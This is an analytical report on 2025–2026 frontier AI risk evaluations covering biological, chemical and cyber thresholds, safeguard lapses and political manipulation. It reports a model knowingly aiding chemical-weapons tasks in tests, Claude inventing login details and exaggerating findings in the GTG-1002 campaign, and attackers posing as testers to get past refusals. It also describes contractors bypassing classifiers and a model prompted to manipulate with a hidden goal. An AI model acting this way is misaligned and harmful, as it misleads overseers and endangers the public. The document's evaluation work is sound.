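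More people succeeded at individual tasks than at the whole sequence, so the results for individual tasks are more informative. Pooling them, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. On their statistical assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true factor is between 0.74 and 2.62. The low end would mean that models cut a novice's chance of success by about a quarter, and the high end is slightly more than the factor that added 150 expected deaths a year in the earlier invented example. The trial is therefore good evidence against an enormous effect on these tasks, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

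The trial also tested models from mid-2025. AI systems have since become much better, including at using tools and working on a problem for hours, so the result may understate what a novice could now do. No comparable published trial appears to have used 2026 models. However, novices' performance may not have improved as quickly as the models' scores. Models already did well on biology questions in 2025, and most of the novices who used them still could not finish the work.

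The trial weakens any argument that infers directly from a virology score that a model could help someone build a weapon. But it is a poor reason to drop the CB-1 safeguards, because a developer would have to assume that a result from 2025 still held for a much stronger model.

### New weapons and the changed threshold

Practical skill is less of an obstacle for the teams in the CB-2 threat model, and Anthropic's judgement about them has become much harder to make. Part of the difficulty is the definition, which Anthropic changed on May 26, 2026, two weeks before it published the Mythos 5 card.

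Under the old wording, a model reached CB-2 if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause catastrophes far beyond COVID-19. In April, Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such help by making people more productive. It said that it had always meant a much bigger step, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text. The new version sets a stricter test for help, requiring the model to substitute for scarce experts, but lowers the threshold for harm to catastrophes comparable with COVID-19.

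thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts substitution for experts as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that route. A model might make an existing expert team much faster without replacing anyone. He also wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count, because a company in a hurry to release a model will always be able to find reasons.

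The wording matters for Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that the model could probably speed up well-resourced expert teams working on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success". That help is hard to call insignificant, so under the old definition Anthropic would have had to base its argument on the scale of the harm.

Anthropic changed the rule just before a model came close to it, and outsiders cannot tell whether the change clarified the rule or conveniently weakened it. In its defence, the company announced the likely change two months before the Mythos 5 card, and an earlier version of its policy had set a similarly high bar, at raising a team of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a state-backed weapons programme. The new text may well be closer to what Anthropic meant all along.

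### Why Mythos 5 stayed below CB-2

The evidence that Mythos 5 had crossed the new threshold came mostly from a harmless exercise in plant biology. Six PhD-level biologists, three specialists in the field and three generalists, were each paired with an expert in using AI models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

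With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five if they and the specialists were equally good, so the exercise does not show that generalists do better. It is better evidence that the specialists had no large advantage, because a large advantage would rarely leave all three specialist teams below two generalist teams. Since every team had the model, the exercise can't show whether Mythos 5 removed that advantage or whether specialist knowledge mattered little for this task even without the model.

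A second piece of evidence came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. It had given 57 skilled people a puzzle in which they predicted how well unfamiliar RNA sequences would perform and then designed better ones. Mythos 5's average score beat 90% of the people at prediction and at least three-quarters of them at design, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. The sequences were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

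The model was limited to two hours of tool use for those scores, close to what the human participants had. Anthropic separately gave it 24 hours and reports from eight earlier attempts, and most of its scores improved. A real weapons team would have months, so the two-hour scores probably understate what such a team could get from the model.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for judging that Mythos 5 fell short:

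- It was weak at open-ended invention. It recombined published knowledge reliably but rarely produced anything that reviewers considered new, and it tended to over-complicate its designs.
- It had poor strategic judgement. It accepted whatever plan the user proposed, sometimes carried out steps in which it had itself detected flaws, and underestimated how errors build up over a long project.

Other tests had similar results. Five teams of three people used the model to build catastrophic biological scenarios, and experts found critical gaps in all of their plans. In chemistry, seven PhD chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet. Specialists rated the model's help as close to their own level and occasionally near that of a world-leading expert, but they also found basic arithmetic errors and figures that the model had invented and presented as certain.

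A well-funded team could cope with many of these faults. It could check the arithmetic, and Anthropic expects better software around the model to reduce invented citations and data. The team would have more trouble supplying a specialist's sense of which new approach will work, which is where Mythos 5 did worst. Anthropic's conclusion is therefore reasonable, though it depends heavily on how a few reviewers judged originality. Anthropic described the experts' ratings of Mythos 5 mostly in words, so readers cannot apply the one-third rule it used in April. Anthropic also could not test any of the biological designs in a laboratory.

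Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called the decision "much less clear" than for earlier models. It placed the model near the threshold and thought it might already replace world-class experts in a few areas. It rated the risk from new weapons as low, but higher than for any previous model. Anthropic then took much the same precautions as it would have for a model over the threshold. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that divert advanced biology requests to a weaker model, and gave only vetted researchers access to the full abilities. It later judged that the successor, Mythos 5.1, did not cross CB-2 either.

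### Who checks the judgement

Outsiders do much of the testing behind these ratings. Deloitte's specialists tried to get dangerous help from Mythos 5, Dyno graded the RNA puzzle, and SecureBio developed or helped to develop all three of the automated CB-1 tests. But Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee, decides whether a model is above or below a threshold.

Outside review of that decision is rarer. SecureBio's report on one of Anthropic's recent Risk Reports describes one way to do it, in which an assessor sees the non-public data behind a rating, asks the company follow-up questions and then publishes conclusions. SecureBio helped design the tests, so it understands them unusually well but is not the ideal judge of whether they are the right ones. A second reviewer who had no part in designing them would add more on that question.

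Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi thinks it should next time. Anthropic let outside testers examine a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for risks from autonomous behaviour but disclosed no equivalent assessment for biology and chemistry. The biology and chemistry ratings would benefit most from an outside assessment because they depend most on unpublished opinion.

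### Eleven months without the classifiers

Even a good test of a model cannot show whether its safeguards are switched off. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in its second Risk Report that its blocking classifiers had not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges.

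The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the slower layer of monitoring had nothing to review. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic wrote that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the novices in the CB-1 threat model. Anthropic also said that someone planning an attack could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

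Anthropic used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to check everything the contractors had typed for misuse. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and all but 62 of the remaining 440 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

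The Next Web reports that Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. The search supports that view only to the extent that Sonnet 5 can recognise disguised requests. Staff appear to have read only transcripts that Sonnet 5 had already flagged, so their review would not show how many it had missed. A patient attacker who asked ordinary, separate questions would be the hardest to find.

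Anthropic also corrected its February rating for known weapons from "very low" to "low", because the earlier report had not considered the feedback platforms. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security-minded reading of the document, two of the report's four threat models moved up in severity, but neither went above "low". Anthropic had already used "low but still not negligible" in the Mythos 5 card in June, although it called the card's conclusions very similar to February's.

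Anthropic wrote that the discovery made other problems of the same kind more likely. One had already occurred in April, when a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic closed that route within a day of hearing about it from an outsider. In both cases, the original rating could have been wrong even if the classifiers were excellent, because the company had misjudged where they were running.

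People try to misuse the models in this way. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. According to the US radio station WDBO, they include attempts at research that could have led to biological weapons, among them a request to help make a virus more harmful. Such cases are evidence of demand but reveal little about uplift, because nobody knows how far the same people would have got without the model.

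### Misuse or misalignment?

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 described tests in which the model operated a computer through the screen by clicking and typing. In some of these tests, it knowingly supported efforts towards chemical weapons in small ways. SOFX, a military news site, reported the finding under the headline *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026).

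The user supplied the aim in these tests, so this looks like misuse. The obvious remedy is therefore better refusals and filters, both for models that act on a screen and for those that chat. On that view, the main question is how much the model's help added. If a model fills in a form that the user could easily have filled in alone, it provides almost no uplift, so the act hardly affects a CB-1 rating.

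Anthropic had trained the model to refuse to help with chemical weapons, but the model complied while recognising what the work was for. Anthropic's August definition, which thezvi quotes, counts a model's internal processing as misaligned if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, and if it could plausibly affect the output. Knowingly helping with a chemical weapon clearly meets this definition. It also meets the condition thezvi would add, that the person must find it unjustified on reflection.

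"Misuse" refers to whose plan it was, and "misalignment" refers to what went wrong in the model. The Opus 4.6 tests contain both, but show little sign of the more alarming kind of misalignment, in which a model pursues a goal of its own and hides it. Anthropic found limited misalignment that depended on context and no dangerous, coherent goals.

Anthropic's later practice is consistent with counting such behaviour twice. For Mythos 5, it reported tests of malicious computer use under safeguards against misuse, and also measured "cooperation with misuse" in its alignment assessment. A developer that looked only at uplift could dismiss each small act of help as worthless to the user and fail to notice that its model had stopped refusing.

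## Help with cyberattacks

This category covers help with breaking into computer systems, stealing from them or disrupting them, including attacks that a model carries out by itself. The evidence on hacking is more direct than the evidence on biology, because developers can test a model by letting it attack a copy of a real program but cannot let it make a biological virus. Over seven months in 2026, OpenAI went from a precautionary High rating to its first Critical rating.

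### What the thresholds measure

A model can help a person run an attack, for example by explaining a tool or correcting a program. It can also automate known attacks, so that one criminal can hit hundreds of companies with methods that security staff already understand. The rarest ability is to find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. Specialists call a flaw unknown to the software's maker a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it.

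| Threshold | What the model can do | Target |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Tier 1 | Match public sources, or give material technical help to an attack that uses known methods | Any |
| OpenAI, High and Tier 2 | Remove obstacles to attacking on a larger scale, by automating whole operations or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | "Reasonably hardened" for whole operations |
| OpenAI, Critical and Tier 3 | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity without human help, or invent and carry out new attack strategies from a general goal | Many hardened critical systems for zero-days; hardened targets for new strategies |
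| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause severe additional expected harm | Any |

A hardened system is one whose owner has closed unnecessary ways in and added protections. The numbered tiers come from OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which also specifies that the help in Tier 2 goes to small organisations.

OpenAI addresses help to human attackers mainly in its lowest tier. A model can reach the High tier by either automating attacks or discovering vulnerabilities, while the Critical tier requires it to succeed against hardened systems with almost no human direction. Google's threshold depends on an estimate of how much harm the model would add, so a model could reach it through any of these abilities, including ordinary help to a skilled attacker.

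Published cyberattack tests mostly measure models working alone. A model that made an expert hacker five times as productive but could not finish an attack by itself would score badly on nearly all of them. Biology tests focus more on how much a model helps a person, because a person has to do the laboratory work.

### A precautionary High

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, and treated it as High for cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives the same reason OpenAI gave for biology in 2025: the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out.

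OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills: finding advanced flaws, carrying out an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to repeat the damage or avoid discovery. It used one test for each skill. In capture-the-flag contests, a model breaks into a prepared system to retrieve hidden text. In CVE-Bench, the model looks for real flaws in web applications without seeing their source code. In OpenAI's Cyber Range, the model carries out a multi-step operation on an imitation network.

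GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass OpenAI's threshold on all three tests, though it scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of them. The models tied at capture-the-flag, and on CVE-Bench the newer one succeeded 90% of the time against 87%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the difference is about three successes in 102 attempts, which could easily be chance. Yet OpenAI had rated GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it lacked consistency, which OpenAI uses CVE-Bench to measure.

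OpenAI considers passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. The contests follow scripted routes, CVE-Bench covers only web applications, and the simulated network had no defenders.

OpenAI placed light restrictions on the model. According to its developer guide, *Cyber Safety*, the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing credentials. Automated monitors sent high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2, which OpenAI expected to affect very few requests. The company also began a scheme to give vetted defenders fuller access, and Fortune (2026) reported that it offered $10 million in credits for work on cyber defence.

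### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which it had not yet released. It cited preliminary evaluations from the previous few days and expert assessments, and said it had reached its conclusion the night before. The announcement gave outsiders an early warning, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) contains no test scores for them to check.

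At this stage the restrictions applied inside OpenAI. The company paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. These rules included isolated test environments, limited network access and encryption of the model's weights. Monitors read the model's written reasoning during training and testing and alerted security staff to risky actions. The Hugging Face break-in had happened the month before but did not involve Astra.

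OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on September 1 and published some of its evidence. Two days later it released the model and a much fuller account, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different old one it had memorized. OpenAI then tested it on 20 serious V8 flaws made public after its training data ended. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

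The strongest evidence came from long runs against real, widely used software. OpenAI told Astra to break into a browser and the core of an operating system. OpenAI's experts supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In the operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control within 12 hours.

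Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found a severe flaw in a widely used cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

The Critical definition requires zero-day exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems". OpenAI described success against one browser and one operating system that it considered hardened, while Irregular saw none against targets that it considered fully hardened, so the evidence does not clearly meet the definition. The rating depends on how much protection makes a system "hardened", which the definition does not specify. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading. If that reading was wrong, the main downside was extra delay and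 more refusals of legitimate work.

OpenAI planned its safeguards around three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure such as industrial control systems, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. The financial intrusion could fall well short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that the Preparedness Framework includes in its definition of severe harm. OpenAI also considered users who split an attack into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, which a filter that checks one answer at a time would miss.

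In tests that used jailbreaks to seek help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made Astra's refusals stricter for accounts it considered risky, and at first let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced security work.

The Critical rating soon became more common. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, and thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes its finding that both are Critical. GPT-6 Sol, released in September, had been rated only High. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra took control in 53.5% of attempts and GPT-6.2 Sol in 50.5%, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Sol costs developers a quarter as much as GPT-6.2 Astra, so most of this ability is now available in a model meant for everyday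 work. Irregular's 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved.

### The 32-step network

Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, so its Mythos models have no rating to compare with Astra's. The best public comparison comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from looking around to taking full control. AISI estimates that people would need 20 hours to finish it.

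In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap that large would still arise by chance more than a third of the time. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulation involving industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is better evidence of progress, because the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a model can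 become notably more capable without a new release, so a developer's rating can go out of date while the model's name stays the same.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take experts. In February it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above that trend. They succeeded at nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI could no longer measure their limits precisely.

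### Simulated and defended networks

The Last Ones is easier than an attack on a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, which a real attacker must first obtain. The network is small, and AISI built a route through it. Nobody monitors the network, so the model can set off alarms without consequence. A real network also contains years of irrelevant files and forgotten machines that make a route harder to find. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

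AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with no planted route. The network represents a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has separate zones, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and software that blocks suspicious programs. AISI published the results on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

| Simulated network | Model | Attempts completed successfully |
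|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | Every run that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed at the test. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours and cost about $50, so money would hardly limit an attacker.

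The result still falls short of a successful attack on a defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that no security team responded to the attack, some Windows protections were off for technical reasons, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The whole network was also on the company's own premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services.

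An attack lasting 15 hours gives a security team time to notice and stop it. A model trying to avoid detection might take longer or fail, and Zero Energy did not test that. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre makes the same reservation in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test may have been harder than attacking an organisation with old software and nobody monitoring its network at night.

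### The GTG-1002 campaign

Tests cannot show whether attackers use models in this way. The best-known case of such use is a spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the US consultancy Booz Allen, treats the operation as the point when AI went from assisting hackers to doing the hacking itself.

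Anthropic reported that the group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people made a few important decisions in each attack. The operators had posed as security testers to get the model to cooperate. Anthropic closed the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

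Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, saw little new in the attackers' methods and criticised Anthropic for not publishing indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other organisations check whether the same group had attacked them. Dan Tentler, another specialist, questioned how the attackers could get such reliable work from a model that often frustrated other users. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details, so the operators had to check its results.

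The 80% to 90% figure is a share of the tasks, but people may have kept the most difficult ones, such as choosing the targets and deciding when to go further. Only Anthropic could see the records behind the estimate, and a company that sells AI for cyber defence has some interest in a dramatic account. Still, Anthropic disclosed that its own safeguards had failed and that the model had invented results, which makes the model look less capable. The case is reasonable evidence that attackers were automating known methods in 2025, but poor evidence of autonomous discovery, because the group relied largely on existing tools.

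By late 2026, reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks were more common. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a well-written fraudulent email to a break-in that a model ran by itself, so counting these incidents does little to show which threshold matters most in practice.

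### Trusted access for defenders

GTG-1002 also illustrates why refusals alone work badly for hacking. A security tester and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a system and prove that it is exploitable. A model that refuses both to stop the criminal also leaves the tester's client exposed. Developers have therefore started to decide whether to help based on who is asking. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* describes a trial scheme based on identity and trust, which began with GPT-5.3-Codex. The scheme has since become part of a larger programme called Daybreak.

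The system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that Daybreak Blue, the version for approved defenders, completed far more security-testing requests than the ordinary version. Daybreak Blue completed 92% of requests to prove a flaw by writing an exploit, while the ordinary version completed 2.4%. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures were 76.9% and 7.4%. Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary hacking requests, most of which were presumably outside its permitted uses.

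The hacking model that OpenAI released in November is more specialised. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within limits set by researchers. OpenAI offered it first to customers in a more restricted tier, Daybreak Red. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, the model found at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The article's two sources differ on what it did for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. CyberScoop reported that the model had written exploits for 948 flaws, while TechCrunch reported that it had prepared patches for 948 potential issues, in a search costing $1.2 million. An exploit proves that a flaw is dangerous, but a potential issue may be harmless, so the benefit could be much smaller than that of fixing 948 dangerous flaws.

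Even so, the argument for trusted access is stronger in cybersecurity than in biology. A defender who finds a software flaw can often have it fixed within days, and the fix protects everyone who installs it. A new biological virus has no comparable remedy. Defenders also need to work at scale, because they must find as many flaws as possible, while an attacker may need only one.

The benefit depends on people installing the fixes. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench came from flaws that already had fixes, and the model had access to both the descriptions and the fixes. An attacker with a similar model could use a published fix as a guide to attacking anyone who hadn't installed it. Haigh therefore advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours rather than days, and to disconnect old systems they cannot update.

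Vetting brings its own risks, because a thief could take over an approved account or an approved user could go beyond the agreed work. OpenAI includes both risks in its threat model. It keeps monitoring approved users and requires individual members to turn on extra account security before using Daybreak Blue.

The Vanguard USA cites security researchers with the opposite complaint, that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers using open-weight models, which anyone can download and strip of safeguards. Infobae reports that OpenAI further tightened its default restrictions for GPT-6.2 and acknowledged that the new models were less useful than GPT-6 Astra even for permitted security work. The restrictions are worth this loss of usefulness only while freely available models remain much weaker than the restricted ones, because refusing a legitimate defender protects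 nobody once attackers can download a model of similar ability.

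## Political manipulation and persuasion

Developers have to decide which kinds of political influence are harmful before they can test for them, and they have not settled the question. A voter who changes sides after talking to a chatbot may have believed a lie or learned something true, and the vote looks the same either way. A successful hack, by contrast, leaves a compromised system that a tester can inspect. OpenAI has tracked the risk of political manipulation, dropped it and partly restored it in less than three years.

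### What counts as manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., Google DeepMind, 2026) treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, is one form of manipulation.

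Disinformation is false material that someone spreads on purpose. An influence operation is a coordinated effort to sway a population, usually by people who hide who they are. It may spread disinformation or promote accurate stories through fake accounts. A chatbot can also manipulate one person without being part of an influence operation, for example by frightening them into a bad investment.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines harmful manipulation as risks from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate opinion or undermine democratic processes. Google DeepMind's exploratory level for manipulation covers models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts while people interact with them, if severe additional harm could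 reasonably result. This level concerns a model's ability to influence its own users, whereas OpenAI's definition is mostly about people using a model to manipulate others.

If a political party openly ran a chatbot that gave voters accurate arguments for its candidate, and 200,000 people switched sides, Akbulut and colleagues would call this rational persuasion, because the chatbot's aim is open and voters are free to weigh the evidence. It probably falls outside OpenAI's definition too, since an accurate argument is hard to describe as distortion. But if a foreign government ran the same chatbot in secret, OpenAI could call it election interference.

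The honest chatbot would still score as highly effective in Google's experiments, which count changes of belief regardless of how the model achieved them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore call this measure "persuasive efficacy". OpenAI would have separate grounds to act because, according to its 2025 Preparedness Framework, it bans the use of its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, with no exception for accurate arguments.

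Suppose a foreign agency uses a model to write 10,000 false posts about a candidate, and 300 people read them. This is an influence operation under OpenAI's definition, although it does almost no harm. It falls well short of Google's level because few people change their minds and the readers never talk to the model. Since Google's level covers only interactions with the model, even a successful operation might not reach it, and a model that was exceptionally good at running fake local newspapers could stay below it.

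### Persuasion leaves OpenAI's list and returns

In December 2023, persuasion was one of four risks that OpenAI tracked, along with cybersecurity, CBRN weapons and model autonomy. Each risk had four levels, from Low to Critical, and OpenAI could release a model only if the model rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place. Medium persuasion meant content about as convincing as ordinary human writing. Critical persuasion meant content that could convince "almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interest, as quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

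OpenAI's models reached Medium in August 2024, when the GPT-4o system card rated the persuasion risk of the model's text just above the threshold for Medium and that of its voice Low. On political topics, the model's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers, but they did better in 3 of 12 comparisons. In December 2024, OpenAI also rated o1, its first full reasoning model, Medium. In a test based on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, o1's arguments were more persuasive than roughly 80% to 90% of the human replies.

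OpenAI removed the category four months later, saying that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It cited its own contributions, including its work with C2PA, an industry body that sets standards for labelling the origin of media, and its support for state legislation on the same subject in Florida and California. It also relied on its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, to prohibit political manipulation.

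A stolen election might not directly cause deaths, injuries or economic damage, so OpenAI could apply its definition correctly and still leave out a harm that many people would consider severe.

thezvi finds the appeal to society unpersuasive. He accepts that society has to deal with the milder risks, but argues in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that no social response could cope with a model at the old Critical level, or perhaps even at High, which OpenAI had compared to a "country-wide change agent". He also argues that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem. This is a stronger objection to removing the category entirely than to lowering its priority. OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its new Research Categories instead.

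Google, by contrast, added its exploratory level for harmful manipulation in September 2025. OpenAI put manipulation back into its published policies in May 2026, without tiers, in the framework it wrote to meet legal requirements. Manipulation is still absent from the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

NDTV's *OpenAI Rewrites Rulebook, 5 Core Values, Human Intent To Lead New Models* reports that OpenAI has also reorganised the Model Spec around five values, including honesty and human agency, and that the company admits its current models do not fully reflect the new text. A rule in the Model Spec is therefore only partial evidence of what a model will do when someone asks it to manipulate voters.

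### Google DeepMind's manipulation study

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health in three countries. Of the participants, 3,749 were in the United States, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India.

Participants first rated their view of a question on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly divided them into three groups of about equal size. One group did not use AI and read flip cards that favoured one side. The other two discussed the question for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. For one of these groups, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other, they named no tactics and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation.

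Participants then rated their view again and made two decisions that they believed were real:

- In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaigning non-profit.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their choice.
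- In health, they chose between two food supplements, and could ask to see a health adviser or give up some of their bonus for a trial supply.

The non-profits, funds and supplements were all fictitious, as participants learned afterwards.

The study measured efficacy by comparing how often people in each group changed their beliefs or acted. The table gives the statistically significant differences, with the three countries combined.

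| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing view | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards, and the group with manipulative instructions did best | The AI without manipulative instructions did worse than the cards |
| Switched to the other side | Both AI groups beat the cards | Both AI groups beat the cards | Only the AI with manipulative instructions beat the cards |
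| Signed the petition or asked for advice | Both AI groups beat the cards | No difference found | No difference found |
| Gave up or staked money | No difference found | Both AI groups beat the cards | No difference found |

The second measure was propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative tactics. Another AI model checked the replies in the policy experiments for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the researchers had asked the model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they had given it only a goal.

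In the policy experiments, the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies but did not detectably increase the model's effect. The conversation and its one-sided arguments may account for most of that effect. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, while attacks on an out-group were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. The model may also have appealed to fear when somebody was already resisting, which would make the tactic look less effective than it was.

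*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google's public summary of the research, notes that the AI was least effective on health. This offers limited reassurance to people who ask chatbots for medical advice, because the health cards used for comparison changed people's views more than the policy and finance cards did. The health cards contained supposed reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health, possibly because of its safety training.

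Results also differed by country, with 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the US or UK showing statistically significant differences. A test on American or British volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how a model would affect an Indian election, yet most published persuasion research has used Western samples.

King calls the study's method the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. The study's design gives more support to the warning. The researchers could not ethically cause serious harm, so they measured small decisions about invented products and causes. They tested text conversations with individuals and did not study group effects or a model's use as a tool for writing propaganda.

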